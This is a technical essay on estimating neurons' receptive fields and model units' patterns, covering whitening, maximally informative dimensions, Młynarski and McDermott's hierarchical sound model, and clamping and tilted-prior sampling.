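Lesica and colleagues correct for skew by weighting the stimuli as if their distribution were spherically symmetric. After whitening, they group stimuli of the same length and estimate how often each one occurs. They then weight each stimulus by the average frequency for its length divided by its own frequency, so a stimulus half as common as the average for its length counts twice.

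This requires estimating how common each stimulus is, which becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. A few very rare stimuli can also receive enormous weights, so Lesica and colleagues leave out the longest stimuli and cap the weights. But no weighting can make up for stimuli that never occur, such as a pixel darker than black.

They tested the correction on ten ganglion cells from salamander retinas, using a light whose brightness followed a natural sequence. They estimated each cell's filter from one part of the recording and used it to predict the cell's responses in another. With the correction, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was on average 5% higher than with whitening alone, and up to 13% higher for single cells. The improvement was consistent but modest, so for these cells whitening had already removed most of the distortion that affects prediction.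 Filters estimated from white noise did worst, and the fully corrected filters gave correlations that were on average 11% higher, probably because the neurons process natural light differently from noise.

### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues replace the average with a search for the direction in which the stimuli before spikes differ most from the stimuli as a whole. Their method, maximally informative dimensions, assumes that the response depends on only a few weighted sums of the input, but it allows any input distribution and any form of nonlinearity.

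The search starts from a guess $v$, for which one of the presented stimuli is good enough. The program computes the weighted sum $v \cdot x$ for every stimulus and makes two histograms of the results. One, $P_v(y)$, covers all the stimuli, and the other, $P_v(y \mid \text{spike})$, covers only those that preceded a spike. If $v$ has nothing to do with the neuron and the stimuli are uncorrelated, the two histograms match. The measure of how far they differ is the information that a spike carries about the sum, in bits:

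$$I(v) = \sum_y P_v(y \mid \text{spike})\,\log_2\frac{P_v(y \mid \text{spike})}{P_v(y)}.$$

The program then changes $v$ in small steps to increase $I(v)$. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a step that lowers $I(v)$, which helps it leave a local peak that is not the highest. The ratio of the two final histograms gives the nonlinearity.

The two-pixel unit shows why the true filter gives the highest $I$. Suppose the unit fires whenever its weighted sum is positive, and the histograms have only two bins, for positive and negative sums. With the true filter, $v = (1, -0.5)$, the positive bin contains half of all stimuli and every spike, so $I = \log_2 2 = 1$ bit. With $v$ along the misleading average $(0.6, 0.3)$, the positive bin contains only 79% of the spikes, and $I$ drops to about 0.25 bits. The correlation between the pixels affects both histograms in the same way, so it doesn't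 have to be divided out afterwards.

For a neuron with one filter, no direction can give more information than the filter. An experimenter can check whether one filter is enough by measuring the total information per spike, which only requires showing the same stimuli repeatedly and recording how the firing rate changes over time. If the best direction gives less information than this total, and sampling error can't explain the difference, the experimenter then searches for two directions at once.

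On the simulated simple cell, the search used about 50,000 spikes to recover a filter with a projection of 0.920 on the true one. The whitened average reached 0.14 with the equivalent of unlimited data. The new estimate's shortfall from 1 is roughly inversely proportional to the number of spikes, so more spikes would reduce it further. Paninski also proposed an estimator that converges on the correct filter under general conditions, and applied it to recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys.

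Sharpee and colleagues then simulated an auditory neuron's responses to recordings of one person reading Russian prose and another reading English prose. The spike-triggered averages differed between the two languages because the recordings had different power spectra. The most informative directions overlapped almost perfectly with each other and with the simulated neuron's filter.

Speech and photographs can also make the method's results harder to interpret. For a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the information per spike, but a random direction often does as well with natural scenes because so much of their variation is shared. Two directions together captured about 90%, which matched the true pair within the error of the estimate. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence for a particular filter unless it is close to the total.

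Searching for too few directions can also let correlations in the stimuli distort the result again. Sharpee and colleagues prove that if a neuron has two filters and the stimuli are correlated, the best single direction may include components that have no effect on the neuron. They suggest that if the most informative direction changes from one set of stimuli to another, the neuron has adapted. A missed second filter could produce the same change, so an experimenter would have to rule that out first.

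In 2008, Sharpee, Kenneth Miller and Michael Stryker used recordings from simple cells in the visual cortex of cats to compare simpler methods, which ignore the nonlinearity, with methods that allow for it. With noise stimuli, both gave similar filters, as the theory predicts. With natural stimuli, the filters could differ greatly. Allowing for the nonlinearity gave filters that predicted responses better and depended less on the type of stimulus. Regularising the filters from the simpler methods improved their predictions but distorted the cells' apparent tuning, especially for coarse patterns. With either kind of method, the filters from noise and natural stimuli still differed somewhat, so the difference was not purely an artefact of the calculation.

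This method requires a long search that may stop at the wrong peak. Researchers can instead assume a particular form for the nonlinearity and choose the filter that makes the recorded spikes most probable. For some forms, this search has only one peak, which removes the risk, but the filter's accuracy then depends on the assumed form being roughly right.

### Filters instead of generative patterns

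All these methods estimate the filter, which is not always what a researcher wants. *Figure-ground responsive fields of monkey V4 neurons estimated from natural image patches* rejects whitening for V4 neurons that distinguish an object from its background. Whitening an image works much like taking differences between neighbouring pixels, so it would remove the interior of the object and leave only its border. The study aims to map how far the object extends, which a filter over pixels can't show.

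The filter is also the wrong target for someone who wants to know what a latent adds to an input. For the latent whose generative pattern, $(1, 0)$, overlaps with a second latent's, $(0.6, 0.8)$, white noise, whitening and the information search would all estimate the filter, $(1, -0.75)$. If the two latents are independent, the uncorrected average already matches the pattern, and whitening replaces it with the filter. If they tend to occur together, whitening removes the effect of the second latent's activity on the average but still gives the second pixel a negative weight, even though the first latent adds nothing to that pixel.

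Haufe and colleagues' formula can then turn the filter into the pattern if we also know the filters of any latents that occur with the filter's own latent.

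## Generating a unit's pattern in a model of natural sounds

A generative model includes the patterns themselves, so researchers don't have to infer them from filters. In Młynarski and McDermott's sound model, they can look up the pattern for each first-layer latent. A second-layer unit is harder to interpret because it affects sounds only indirectly, by changing how active the first-layer latents are likely to be. To find out what such a unit represents, Młynarski and McDermott clamp it (fix it at a chosen value), generate examples from the model, and average them.

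### From recordings to kernels

The model works on cochleagrams, which show a sound's energy over frequency and time roughly as the ear passes it to the brain. To make one, Młynarski and McDermott send a recording through 65 filters with centre frequencies from 200 hertz to 8 kilohertz. They track the strength of each filter's output over time, raise it to the power 0.3, and keep 320 values a second. The power imitates the ear's compression of loud sounds, so a tenfold increase in amplitude only doubles the value.

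One version of the model was trained on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences, and another on a mix of animal calls and environmental sounds such as footsteps, breaking twigs, wind and flowing water.

The first layer builds a cochleagram from 128 patterns, which they call spectrotemporal kernels:

$$x_{t,f} = \sum_{i=1}^{128} (\varphi_{i,f} * s_i)_t + \xi_{t,f}.$$

Here $x_{t,f}$ is the value in frequency channel $f$ at time $t$, $\varphi_{i,f}$ is the part of kernel $i$ in that channel, $s_i$ is the kernel's coefficient over time, and $\xi_{t,f}$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of the kernel at every moment, scales it by the coefficient at that moment, and adds up the copies:

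$$(\varphi_{i,f} * s_i)_t = \sum_{\tau} \varphi_{i,f}(\tau)\, s_i(t-\tau).$$

Each kernel lasts 203 milliseconds and can start at any time, so the model needs only one kernel for a click rather than one for every possible delay.

The model assumes that the coefficients follow an exponential distribution, which has no negative values:

$$p(s_{i,t}) = \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\exp\left(-\frac{s_{i,t}}{\lambda_i}\right).$$

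Values near zero are the most likely, and large values are rare. The scale $\lambda_i$ sets how wide the distribution is. Every scale stays at 1 during training of the first layer.

To encode a sound, the model looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$E_1 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t,f}\left(\hat{x}_{t,f} - x_{t,f}\right)^2 + \sum_{i}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\sum_{t} s_{i,t},$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction without the noise. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. Searching over every kernel at every moment would take too long, so during training the program takes a 403-millisecond excerpt and finds the 1,024 combinations of kernel and moment that match it best, out of about 16,500. It adjusts those coefficients and sets the others to zero. It then changes the kernels slightly to improve the fit and moves on to another excerpt, 200,000 times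 in all.

### A second layer that sets the scale

The first layer's assumption that coefficients are independent fails for natural sounds. Młynarski and McDermott also noticed a second regularity when they encoded the word "one" spoken twice by the same person, and water poured into a cup on two occasions. Within each pair, the coefficients followed the same general course, but their exact values differed. They therefore treated the coefficients as random draws from a distribution whose scale changes over time, and built a second layer of 100 units to describe that scale:

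$$\lambda_{i,t} = \exp\left[\sum_{j=1}^{100} (B_{j,i} * v_j)_t + \rho_i\right].$$

The weights $B_{j,i}$ describe how unit $j$ affects kernel $i$ over a short stretch of time. The coefficient $v_j$ represents when and how strongly the unit is active, and it can be positive or negative. The constant $\rho_i$ sets the scale of kernel $i$ when every unit is at zero.

The exponential keeps the scale positive and makes the units' effects multiply. With a coefficient of 1, a weight of 0.69 doubles a kernel's scale and a weight of −0.69 halves it. If two active units each double the scale, together they quadruple it. This step seems to matter, since a second layer of ordinary sparse coding found nothing comparable in pilot experiments.

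The second layer learns after the first has finished, by minimising

$$E_2 = \sum_{i,t}\left(\frac{s_{i,t}}{\lambda_{i,t}} + \log\lambda_{i,t}\right) + \alpha\sum_{j,t}|v_{j,t}| + \beta\sum_{j,i,\tau}|B_{j,i}(\tau)|.$$

Minimising the first sum moves each scale towards the coefficient that the first layer found. For a coefficient of 2, the sum is 2 at a scale of 1, falls to its minimum of 1.69 at a scale of 2, and rises to 1.89 at a scale of 4. With this sum alone, the scales would just copy the coefficients. The other two sums prevent this by penalising active units and nonzero weights, so a few units have to account for many coefficients. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of these penalties, and training converged only when $\beta$ was above zero.

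Some of the resulting units raise the scales of a group of similar kernels, such as those at high frequencies. Others, opponent units, raise the scales of one group while lowering those of another. For example, one opponent unit raises the scales of click-like kernels and lowers the scale of a harmonic kernel.

### The sampling procedure

To find the pattern of second-layer unit $j$, Młynarski and McDermott run the model from top to bottom:

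1. Set the coefficient of unit $j$ to 1 and the coefficients of all other second-layer units to 0.
2. Use the weights of unit $j$ to compute every kernel's scale at every moment.
3. Draw a random value for every kernel at every moment from the exponential distribution with that scale.
4. Convolve each kernel with its drawn values and add up the results, which gives one artificial cochleagram.
5. Repeat the drawing and adding many times, and average the cochleagrams.

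The average includes no recordings, so the training sounds affect it only through the kernels, weights and constants that the model learned from them.

### Why the average of real sounds differs

In an appendix, Młynarski and McDermott compare the usual method with their own. For an example kernel and an example second-layer unit, they collect recordings that strongly activate each and average each set. The kernel's average differs from the kernel itself, and the second-layer unit's average differs from its generated pattern. They attribute these differences to strong correlations in natural sounds.

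The co-activation term accounts for this in the kernel's case, because voices that activate a kernel for one harmonic also activate the kernels for other harmonics.

In the second layer, co-activation works through the scales. Suppose unit 1 has a weight of 1 on kernel 1 and none on kernel 2, while unit 2 has a weight of 1 on kernel 2 only. Both kernels have a scale of 1 when the units are at zero. Each unit is either at 1 or at 0, and each is at 1 in 10% of recordings, but unit 2 is at 1 in 70% of the recordings where unit 1 is. Across those recordings, kernel 2 has a mean coefficient of

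$$0.7 \times 2.72 + 0.3 \times 1 = 2.20,$$

compared with 1.17 over the whole dataset. After subtracting the overall mean, the average for unit 1 contains kernel 1 with a value of 1.55 and kernel 2 with a value of 1.03. In the sampling procedure, unit 2 stays at zero, so kernel 2 stays at 1, the same as if neither unit were active.

Second-layer units would affect each other's averages even if they were independent. The contributions of first-layer latents add, so if the latents are independent, subtracting the overall mean is enough to make the average correct. Second-layer units multiply each other's effects, so subtraction doesn't fully remove them. For instance, a unit might have equal weights on two kernels, while an unrelated unit has a weight of 1 on the second kernel and a coefficient of 2 in a tenth of recordings and 0 in the rest. The unrelated unit multiplies the second kernel's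 mean by $0.9 + 0.1 \times e^2 = 1.64$. The second kernel then looks 64% stronger than the first in the average, even though the first unit weights them equally.

The average of real sounds and the generated pattern also differ because second-layer units compete to explain a sound, as first-layer latents do. This competition affects the average, whereas the generated pattern shows only what the unit contributes, not which sounds would activate it.

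To find out what excites or inhibits each unit, Młynarski and McDermott therefore went back to recordings and compared the 25 excerpts that drew the strongest positive response with the 25 that drew the strongest negative one. One unit responded positively to the start of voiced speech and negatively to its end. Another responded positively to vowels separated by silence and negatively to vowels separated by high-frequency noise. For the unit whose 25 strongest positive excerpts were all vowels spoken by men, 23 of the 25 strongest negative ones were vowels spoken by women. This unit's positive and negative excerpts overlapped in the standard plots of frequency and modulation, so a single averaged picture would probably not have revealed the difference either.

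### A formula for the generated pattern

The average over samples has an exact value that anyone with the trained model can compute without sampling. The mean of an exponential variable is its scale, so each kernel's coefficient averages to $\lambda_{i,t}$ over many draws. The rest of the procedure is convolution and addition, and neither changes when means replace random values. Write $b_i$ for the scale of kernel $i$ when every second-layer coefficient is 0. If unit $j$ is at 1 at time zero and at 0 otherwise, the average cochleagram approaches

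$$G_{t,f} = \sum_{i}\sum_{\tau} \varphi_{i,f}(\tau)\; b_i \exp\big(B_{j,i}(t-\tau)\big).$$

Sampling converges slowly. The standard deviation of an exponential variable equals its mean, so with 100 samples the typical error in one coefficient's average is 10% of the mean. Reducing the error to 1% takes 10,000 samples. The formula needs one pass and has no sampling error.

The individual samples still show how much examples of the same pattern can vary. About 63% of draws from an exponential distribution fall below the mean, and 5% are more than three times the mean, so a pattern that depends on one strongly active kernel varies a lot between samples. If thirty kernels contribute equally to the same point, the standard deviation there falls to 18% of the mean. Two samples for one unit can look quite different, much like the two recordings of the word "one".

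However, unlike real examples, the samples lack any coordination among kernels that the scales don't capture. Given the scales, the model draws each kernel's value independently of the others, and independently from one moment to the next.

The formula also shows that the value of 1 in the first step is a convention that affects the result. A kernel's coefficient changes only the strength of the pattern it adds to a sound, but a second-layer unit's coefficient also changes the pattern's shape. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on one kernel and 0.5 on another, with equal baselines. The first kernel's scale rises about 2.1 times as much as the second's at a coefficient of 0.1, 2.6 times as much at 1, and 5.5 times as much at 3. The recordings that activate the unit most may have coefficients far from 1, so this choice could explain part of the gap between their average and the generated pattern.

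### The baseline

When every second-layer coefficient is 0, the exponential is still positive, so the kernels remain active and the model generates sound. Every generated pattern includes this baseline activity. The table gives the mean coefficients for a unit with weights of 1 and −1 on two kernels, each with a baseline of 1.

| Setting | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit at 0 | 1 | 1 |
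| Unit at 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| Unit at 1, less the baseline | 1.72 | −0.63 |
| Unit at −1, less the baseline | −0.63 | 1.72 |

The unit suppresses kernel 2, but the value of 0.37 is positive, so the generated pattern contains a faint copy of that kernel. Someone looking at the pattern would think the unit weakly favours it. The suppression shows up as a negative value only after the baseline is subtracted. Młynarski and McDermott describe summing the convolved kernels and averaging the results, but do not mention subtracting a baseline.

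The baseline scales don't change over time, so they add a constant level to each frequency channel of a long cochleagram. A brief suppression appears as a dip in that level if the cochleagram extends well before and after the unit's effect, but a suppression that lasts for the whole cochleagram can't be detected from it.

Subtraction also exaggerates excitation relative to suppression, because a kernel's activity can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. With weights of 3 and −3, the changes are 19.1 and −0.95, so a balanced opponent unit would look almost purely excitatory. Taking the logarithm of each scale's ratio to its baseline restores the balance, but this returns the weights $B$, which describe kernels rather than frequencies and times.

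The last row of the table matters because the sign of a second-layer unit is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both its weights and its coefficient doesn't change how the model encodes a sound. Which of the two patterns appears at a setting of 1 therefore depends on the sign that training happened to produce. The two patterns aren't mirror images of each other, so a full description of an opponent unit must include both.

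Młynarski and McDermott's equations give two different values for the baseline. They set $\rho_i$ to the average coefficient of kernel $i$ over the training set. In the main equation, this constant is inside the exponential, which makes the baseline $e^{\rho_i}$. In the training equations, in their first appendix, a constant multiplies the exponential from outside, which makes the baseline the average itself. For two kernels with average coefficients of 0.5 and 0.02, the main equation gives baselines of 1.65 and 1.02, and the appendix gives 0.5 and 0.02. Under the main equation, a kernel that is rare in natural sounds would therefore contribute almost as much to every generated pattern as a common one. They probably intended the appendix version, because they describe the constant as an estimate of the kernel's usual scale. The two versions would match if $\rho_i$ were the logarithm of the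 average.

### How good the evidence is

The argument for generating patterns rests mostly on the structure of the model, and the demonstration adds little to it. Młynarski and McDermott compare the averaged and generated patterns in pictures, for one kernel and one second-layer unit, without measuring the error. The pictures show that the average can be badly wrong, but not how wrong it is for the other 127 kernels and 99 units.

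Correlations also may not explain the whole difference. Cochleagram values are never negative, so a plain average of recordings includes the overall mean of the sounds, which a kernel need not contain. An average of only a few recordings also retains some of their individual details. To separate these causes, one could measure the correlation between average and kernel for all 128 kernels, with and without the overall mean, and for increasing numbers of recordings. Any difference that remained after removing the mean and averaging many recordings would come from co-activation.

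They tested the second layer's training on artificial data. They created nine second-layer units, three of them opponent, and combined them at random to produce scales, then used those scales to draw kernel coefficients. After 1,500 training steps, the model had recovered all nine units, though their order, some signs and some time shifts differed from the originals.

This is good evidence that training can find the right weights when the data follow the model's assumptions. If the kernels are right as well, the formula would then generate the right pattern. But the test didn't compare generated patterns with averages. It also combined its units at random, so it didn't include the co-activation among second-layer units that makes real recordings difficult. A more direct check would be to generate sounds from one unit, encode them again, and see whether that unit becomes active and the others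 stay near zero.

A separate limitation is that the pattern Młynarski and McDermott call "true" is true of the model, and might not describe natural sounds well, let alone neurons. One reason is that the model adds kernels together. Sheikh, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *STRFs in primary auditory cortex emerge from masking-based statistics of natural sounds*, point out that the components of a cochleagram don't add in this way. If two unrelated sounds each produce a value of 1 in some channel, their combined power is twice as large, but after compression the value is only about 1.11, not the 2 that an additive model predicts. Sheikh and colleagues built their model around masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one. The two kinds of model can learn different patterns from the same recordings, because a component's pattern depends partly on the rule for combining it with others.

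A model can predict neurons' responses for the wrong reasons. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, note that a model's features often vary together across natural sounds, so a feature can predict a neural response without driving it. Averaging a unit's most activating inputs misleads for the same reason. Norman-Haignere and McDermott propose testing a model with artificial sounds that produce the same responses in the model as natural sounds do. If the model captures everything that a brain region responds to, the region should respond to both kinds of sound in the same way.

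Młynarski and McDermott offer their units as hypotheses about the auditory cortex and cite some similarities. For example, the second layer responds best to slower modulations than the first does, as the cortex does compared with the thalamus, which relays signals to it. But other models resemble the auditory system too. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding in both auditory midbrain and cortex* describes a network that learned from speech by alternating sparse coding with a step that keeps only the strongest responses. It reports that the network's lower layers resemble neurons in the midbrain and its higher layers resemble recordings from the cortex, although nobody fitted the network to neural data. Such similarities can't establish that a particular model's patterns are the brain's.

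Recordings from ferrets more specifically support the idea that neurons combine simpler patterns. Mukherjee, Babadi and Shamma (2025), in *Sparse high-dimensional decomposition of non-primary auditory cortical receptive fields*, recorded 31 neurons in a secondary auditory area while the animals heard TIMIT sentences and artificial ripples. They described each neuron as a combination of a few features from an established model of the primary auditory cortex. These descriptions predicted responses to sentences left out of the fitting better than ordinary receptive fields did, but they had no such advantage for neurons in the primary cortex.

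This fits a hierarchy in which later neurons pool earlier features. It doesn't test Młynarski and McDermott's second layer in particular, because Mukherjee and colleagues fitted weighted sums of the cochleagram's values, with no stage that sets the scale of random coefficients.

The opponent units are the model's most novel prediction, and the baseline problem affects them most. Młynarski and McDermott knew of no equivalent among auditory neurons. *Humans can use positive and negative spectrotemporal correlations* reports signs of opponency between rising and falling pitch on both sides of the human auditory cortex. This makes opponency in hearing more plausible in general, but the model's example is opponency between clicks and harmonics.

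### A selectivity index that still uses the average

Although Młynarski and McDermott reject the average as a way to show a unit's pattern, they use it to calculate the feature selectivity index, which measures how selective their units are. The index comes from research on cats by Miller, Escabí and Schreiner, in *Feature Selectivity and Interneuronal Cooperation in the Thalamocortical System*. It compares a neuron's spike-triggered average with each stimulus that preceded a spike. The index is 0 for a neuron that fires at random and 1 for one that fires only when the stimulus exactly matches its average.

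For a model unit, Młynarski and McDermott take the 25 excerpts that activate it most, average them, and compute the correlation of each excerpt with the average. They do the same for randomly chosen excerpts. For each of the two sets of correlations they plot the cumulative distribution, which gives the fraction of correlations below each value, and measure the area under the curve from −1 to 1. With $A_S$ for the strongly activating excerpts and $A_R$ for the random ones, the index is

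$$\text{FSI} = \frac{A_R - A_S}{A_R}.$$

The areas have a simple meaning. The area under a cumulative distribution from −1 to 1 is 1 minus the mean, so if $m_S$ and $m_R$ are the mean correlations, then

$$\text{FSI} = \frac{m_S - m_R}{1 - m_R}.$$

If the strongly activating excerpts have a mean correlation of 0.6 with their average and the random ones have 0.3, the index is $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$.

The cat experiment suited this method better. Miller and colleagues played a synthetic sound for 20 minutes, randomly and independently varying how closely its peaks were spaced in frequency and how fast they moved. They typically recorded thousands of spikes per neuron. The independent variation and the large number of examples both make the average less likely to mislead.

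With natural sounds, a unit can get a high score because of co-activation. If a unit detects one harmonic, the voices that activate it also resemble each other in their other harmonics, and the index counts this resemblance as selectivity. Comparing the activating excerpts with random ones corrects only for what they share with the rest of the dataset.

Using only 25 excerpts also inflates the index, because each excerpt is part of the average it is compared with. If the 25 excerpts were unrelated, each would still have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ with their average, so a unit that responds at random would score about 0.2 instead of 0. With 5,000 spikes, the inflation is only about 0.014.

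Młynarski and McDermott found that second-layer units scored well below first-layer ones, and compared this with a similar drop between layers of the cortex. The small number of excerpts probably doesn't explain the drop in the model, because it raises low scores more than high ones. If every pair of the 25 excerpts has a correlation of 0.25, their mean correlation with the average is 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a very large set. The effect of co-activation is harder to judge, since it could differ between the layers.

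The index can be defended as a measure of how alike a unit's preferred sounds are, for which the average is a reasonable reference. It also allows a comparison with neurons, whose generative patterns nobody knows. But for the first layer, Młynarski and McDermott could have compared each excerpt with the kernel itself. The excerpts would then not have helped produce the pattern they were compared with, and harmonics outside the kernel would not have counted as a match.

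## What the other units do while one unit is held active

The patterns that Młynarski and McDermott generate leave out co-activation between second-layer units because every unit but one stays at zero. Using a generative model doesn't guarantee this. Clamping fixes one unit, and whoever generates the inputs still has to decide what everything else does. The main options are:

- setting the other latents to zero;
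- drawing each of them from its own prior distribution, independently of the clamped one;
- drawing them from a model in which they depend on the clamped one;
- drawing whole inputs from a natural-input prior tilted towards high activation, so that an input becomes more likely the more it excites the unit.

In a linear model, zeros and independent draws both give the latent's own pattern. Coupled draws and the tilted prior bring the co-activation back.

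### Zeros, independent draws and coupled draws

Take inputs built as $x = \sum_j s_j\varphi_j$ plus noise with a mean of zero. Clamping latent $i$ at the value $a$ and averaging many generated inputs gives

$$a\,\varphi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} m_j\,\varphi_j,$$

where $m_j$ is the mean of latent $j$ during the clamping. With the other latents at zero, every $m_j$ is zero and the average is $a\varphi_i$. With independent draws, $m_j$ is the latent's ordinary mean $\bar{s}_j$, whatever the value of $a$. The sum is then a constant background, and subtracting a second average, generated with latent $i$ at 0, leaves $a\varphi_i$ again.

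With coupled draws, $m_j = E[s_j \mid s_i = a]$ changes with $a$, so the subtraction no longer removes it. The same co-activation term that contaminates an average of real inputs remains, so even a model that captured a dataset perfectly would reproduce its misleading averages when sampled this way.

The two latents from before have the patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and a correlation of 0.6. If we hold the first at 2 and either set the second to zero or draw it independently, the generated inputs average $(2, 0)$. If we draw the second according to its correlation with the first, they average $(2, 1.2)$, the same result as averaging real inputs.

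Zeros and independent draws stop agreeing when latents multiply each other's effects, as they do in the second layer of the sound model. Its prior for a second-layer coefficient is proportional to $e^{-\alpha|v|}$. If another unit has a weight $B$ on some kernel, drawing that unit's coefficient from the prior multiplies the kernel's mean activity by

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 - B^2}.$$

A weight of half $\alpha$ raises the kernel's activity by a third, and a weight of $0.8\alpha$ nearly triples it. At $\alpha$ or above, the mean is infinite. The factor differs between kernels, so setting the other units to zero is safer in such a model.

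### Patterns that absorb the correlation

Setting the other units to zero helps only if the pattern $\varphi_i$ is free of co-activation, and training doesn't ensure that. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove that when data come from correlated factors, such as people's height and foot length, a model with independent latents can match the data's distribution only if its latents mix the factors. If each latent encoded one factor, the model would generate tall people with tiny feet as often as if height and foot length were unrelated, leaving less probability for the combinations that are common in the data.

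The two correlated latents above illustrate the mixing. Independent latents with the true patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ would produce uncorrelated pixels, so they can't fit the data. The patterns $(1, 0.6)$ and $(0, 0.8)$ fit exactly, since they give each pixel a variance of 1 and the pair a covariance of 0.6. Clamping the first of these latents at 2 and the other at zero gives $(2, 1.2)$, the same result as coupled draws, even though clamping was supposed to exclude co-activation.

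Träuble and colleagues also tested this in 4,260 trained models, mainly variational autoencoders, neural networks that generate data from latents with an independent prior. They used pictures of simple scenes and deliberately correlated two factors, such as an object's size and the viewing angle. Of 180 models trained on the strongest version of that correlation, even the one with the best score for separating factors had two latents that each changed both size and angle. One followed the main trend in the data, and the other the smaller departures from it.

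Sparse coding can do better, because sparsity gives the model a reason to prefer some patterns over others that fit equally well. But it needs enough latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with two true features. Autoencoders with two latents learned both features correctly even when they were correlated. With only one latent, the results depended on how the features occurred together:

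| How often the second feature occurs | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|
| Equally often with and without the first | The first feature alone |
| 20% with the first, never without it | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| 20% with the first, 10% without it | A mixture, unless the sparsity penalty was strong |
| 10% with the first, 20% without it | The first, minus some of the second |

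The mixing follows from least squares. Suppose the latent detects the first feature $f_1$ perfectly. The decoder pattern that reconstructs the data best is then the difference between the mean input with $f_1$ and the mean input without it:

$$f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \text{not } f_1)\big]\,f_2.$$

The second term is the same co-activation term, stored in the decoder weights. When the second feature never occurs alone, the formula gives it a weight of 0.2. The trained latent's weight for it was slightly higher, probably because the latent's encoder had also begun to respond to the second feature.

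Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and looked for it in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder patterns moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The patterns moved much less in wide autoencoders than in narrow ones, but the movement didn't reach zero even with 65,536 latents. Since a language model probably has more features than any autoencoder has latents, many decoder patterns probably contain some co-activation.

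The harmonic stacks that the sound model learned from speech could be a similar case. One kernel can represent all the harmonics of a voice, so the whole stack would still appear with every other latent set to zero. This isn't necessarily an error, because a stack may describe a voice better than separate harmonics do. But the generated pattern can't show whether the harmonics belong together for any reason other than occurring together in the training data.

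### Clamping a unit in a deep belief network

The coupled version has a longer history in artificial networks. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) used it on deep belief networks, which are stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines. A restricted Boltzmann machine connects a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden units, with no connections within either layer. The units in each layer determine the probability that a unit in the other layer is on. Each machine in the stack learns from the activity of the one below it.

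To see what a unit represents, Erhan and colleagues fixed it at 1 and ran Gibbs sampling on its layer and the layer below. Each round drew the lower layer at random given the upper one, then the rest of the upper layer given the lower one. Every 100 rounds, they passed the current state down through the remaining layers to produce an input. The average of these inputs estimates $E[x \mid h = 1]$, where $h$ is the chosen unit.

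The other units in the layer aren't connected to the clamped one, but they still depend on it through the layer below. Suppose hidden unit A makes pixels 1 and 2 more likely to be on, and hidden unit B does the same for pixels 2 and 3. Each of these connections has a weight of 4, each pixel has a constant of −2, and each hidden unit has a constant of −5. B is then on 27% of the time when A is off and 71% of the time when A is on, because A tends to turn on pixel 2, which makes B more likely to be on. Pixel 3 is on 32% of the time with A off and 66% with A on, although A has no connection to it. If B were held at zero, pixel 3 would be on 12% of the time whether A was on or off.

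Erhan and colleagues tried the method on an enlarged version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 2.5 million training images of 28 by 28 pixels, and on 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels. For comparison, they ran activation maximisation on the same networks. They started from random pixels, climbed the gradient of the unit's activity, and after each step rescaled the image to the average length of the images in the dataset.

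On the digits, the samples for a unit fell into one or two groups, and their average looked like a whole digit or two overlapping digits. Activation maximisation gave sharper images that looked more like parts of digits. Erhan and colleagues suggest that these parts may describe the unit more accurately, because the other units also shape the samples. Coupling would have this effect, since a unit that detects a curved stroke turns on the units that usually accompany it, and together they complete a digit.

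The maximisation was repeated from nine random starting images per unit, and most runs led to roughly the same pattern. Each unit's pattern was also fed to the other units, and it mostly excited the unit it came from. Similar checks on the sampled averages would have helped, but the two methods were compared by eye because there was no objective measure.

The image patches were an easier test than they seem, because Olshausen and Field had already whitened the collection they came from. Whitening removes most second-order correlations, so $Cw$ points almost along $w$. Both methods failed on patches of 20 by 20 pixels. Activation maximisation no longer reached a single answer, and the clamped samples fell into so many groups that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of larger images. Averaging unlike inputs has the same weakness whether they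 come from a camera or a model. Gibbs sampling can also stay in one group for a long time and miss the others.

### Tilting a prior towards the unit

The tilted prior requires no latents, so it can be used with any unit whose activity $s(x)$ one can compute. It multiplies the probability of each input under the prior $p(x)$ by a factor that grows with the activity:

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}.$$

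The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that, of all distributions with the same mean activity, $q$ has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior $p$. This divergence is the mean of $\log(q(x)/p(x))$ over inputs drawn from $q$.

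Staying close to the natural inputs sounds like an advantage, but it preserves their correlations. For a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero and covariance $C$, and a linear unit $s(x) = w \cdot x$,

$$\begin{aligned}\log q(x) &= -\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}C^{-1}x + \beta\, w \cdot x + \text{const} \\ &= -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x - \beta Cw)^{\top}C^{-1}(x - \beta Cw) + \text{const}.\end{aligned}$$

Expanding the second line confirms this, since its cross term is $x^{\top}C^{-1}(\beta Cw) = \beta\,w \cdot x$. So $q$ is also Gaussian, with the same covariance as the prior. Its mean and mode (the most probable input) are both $\beta Cw$, which points in the direction of the spike-triggered average.

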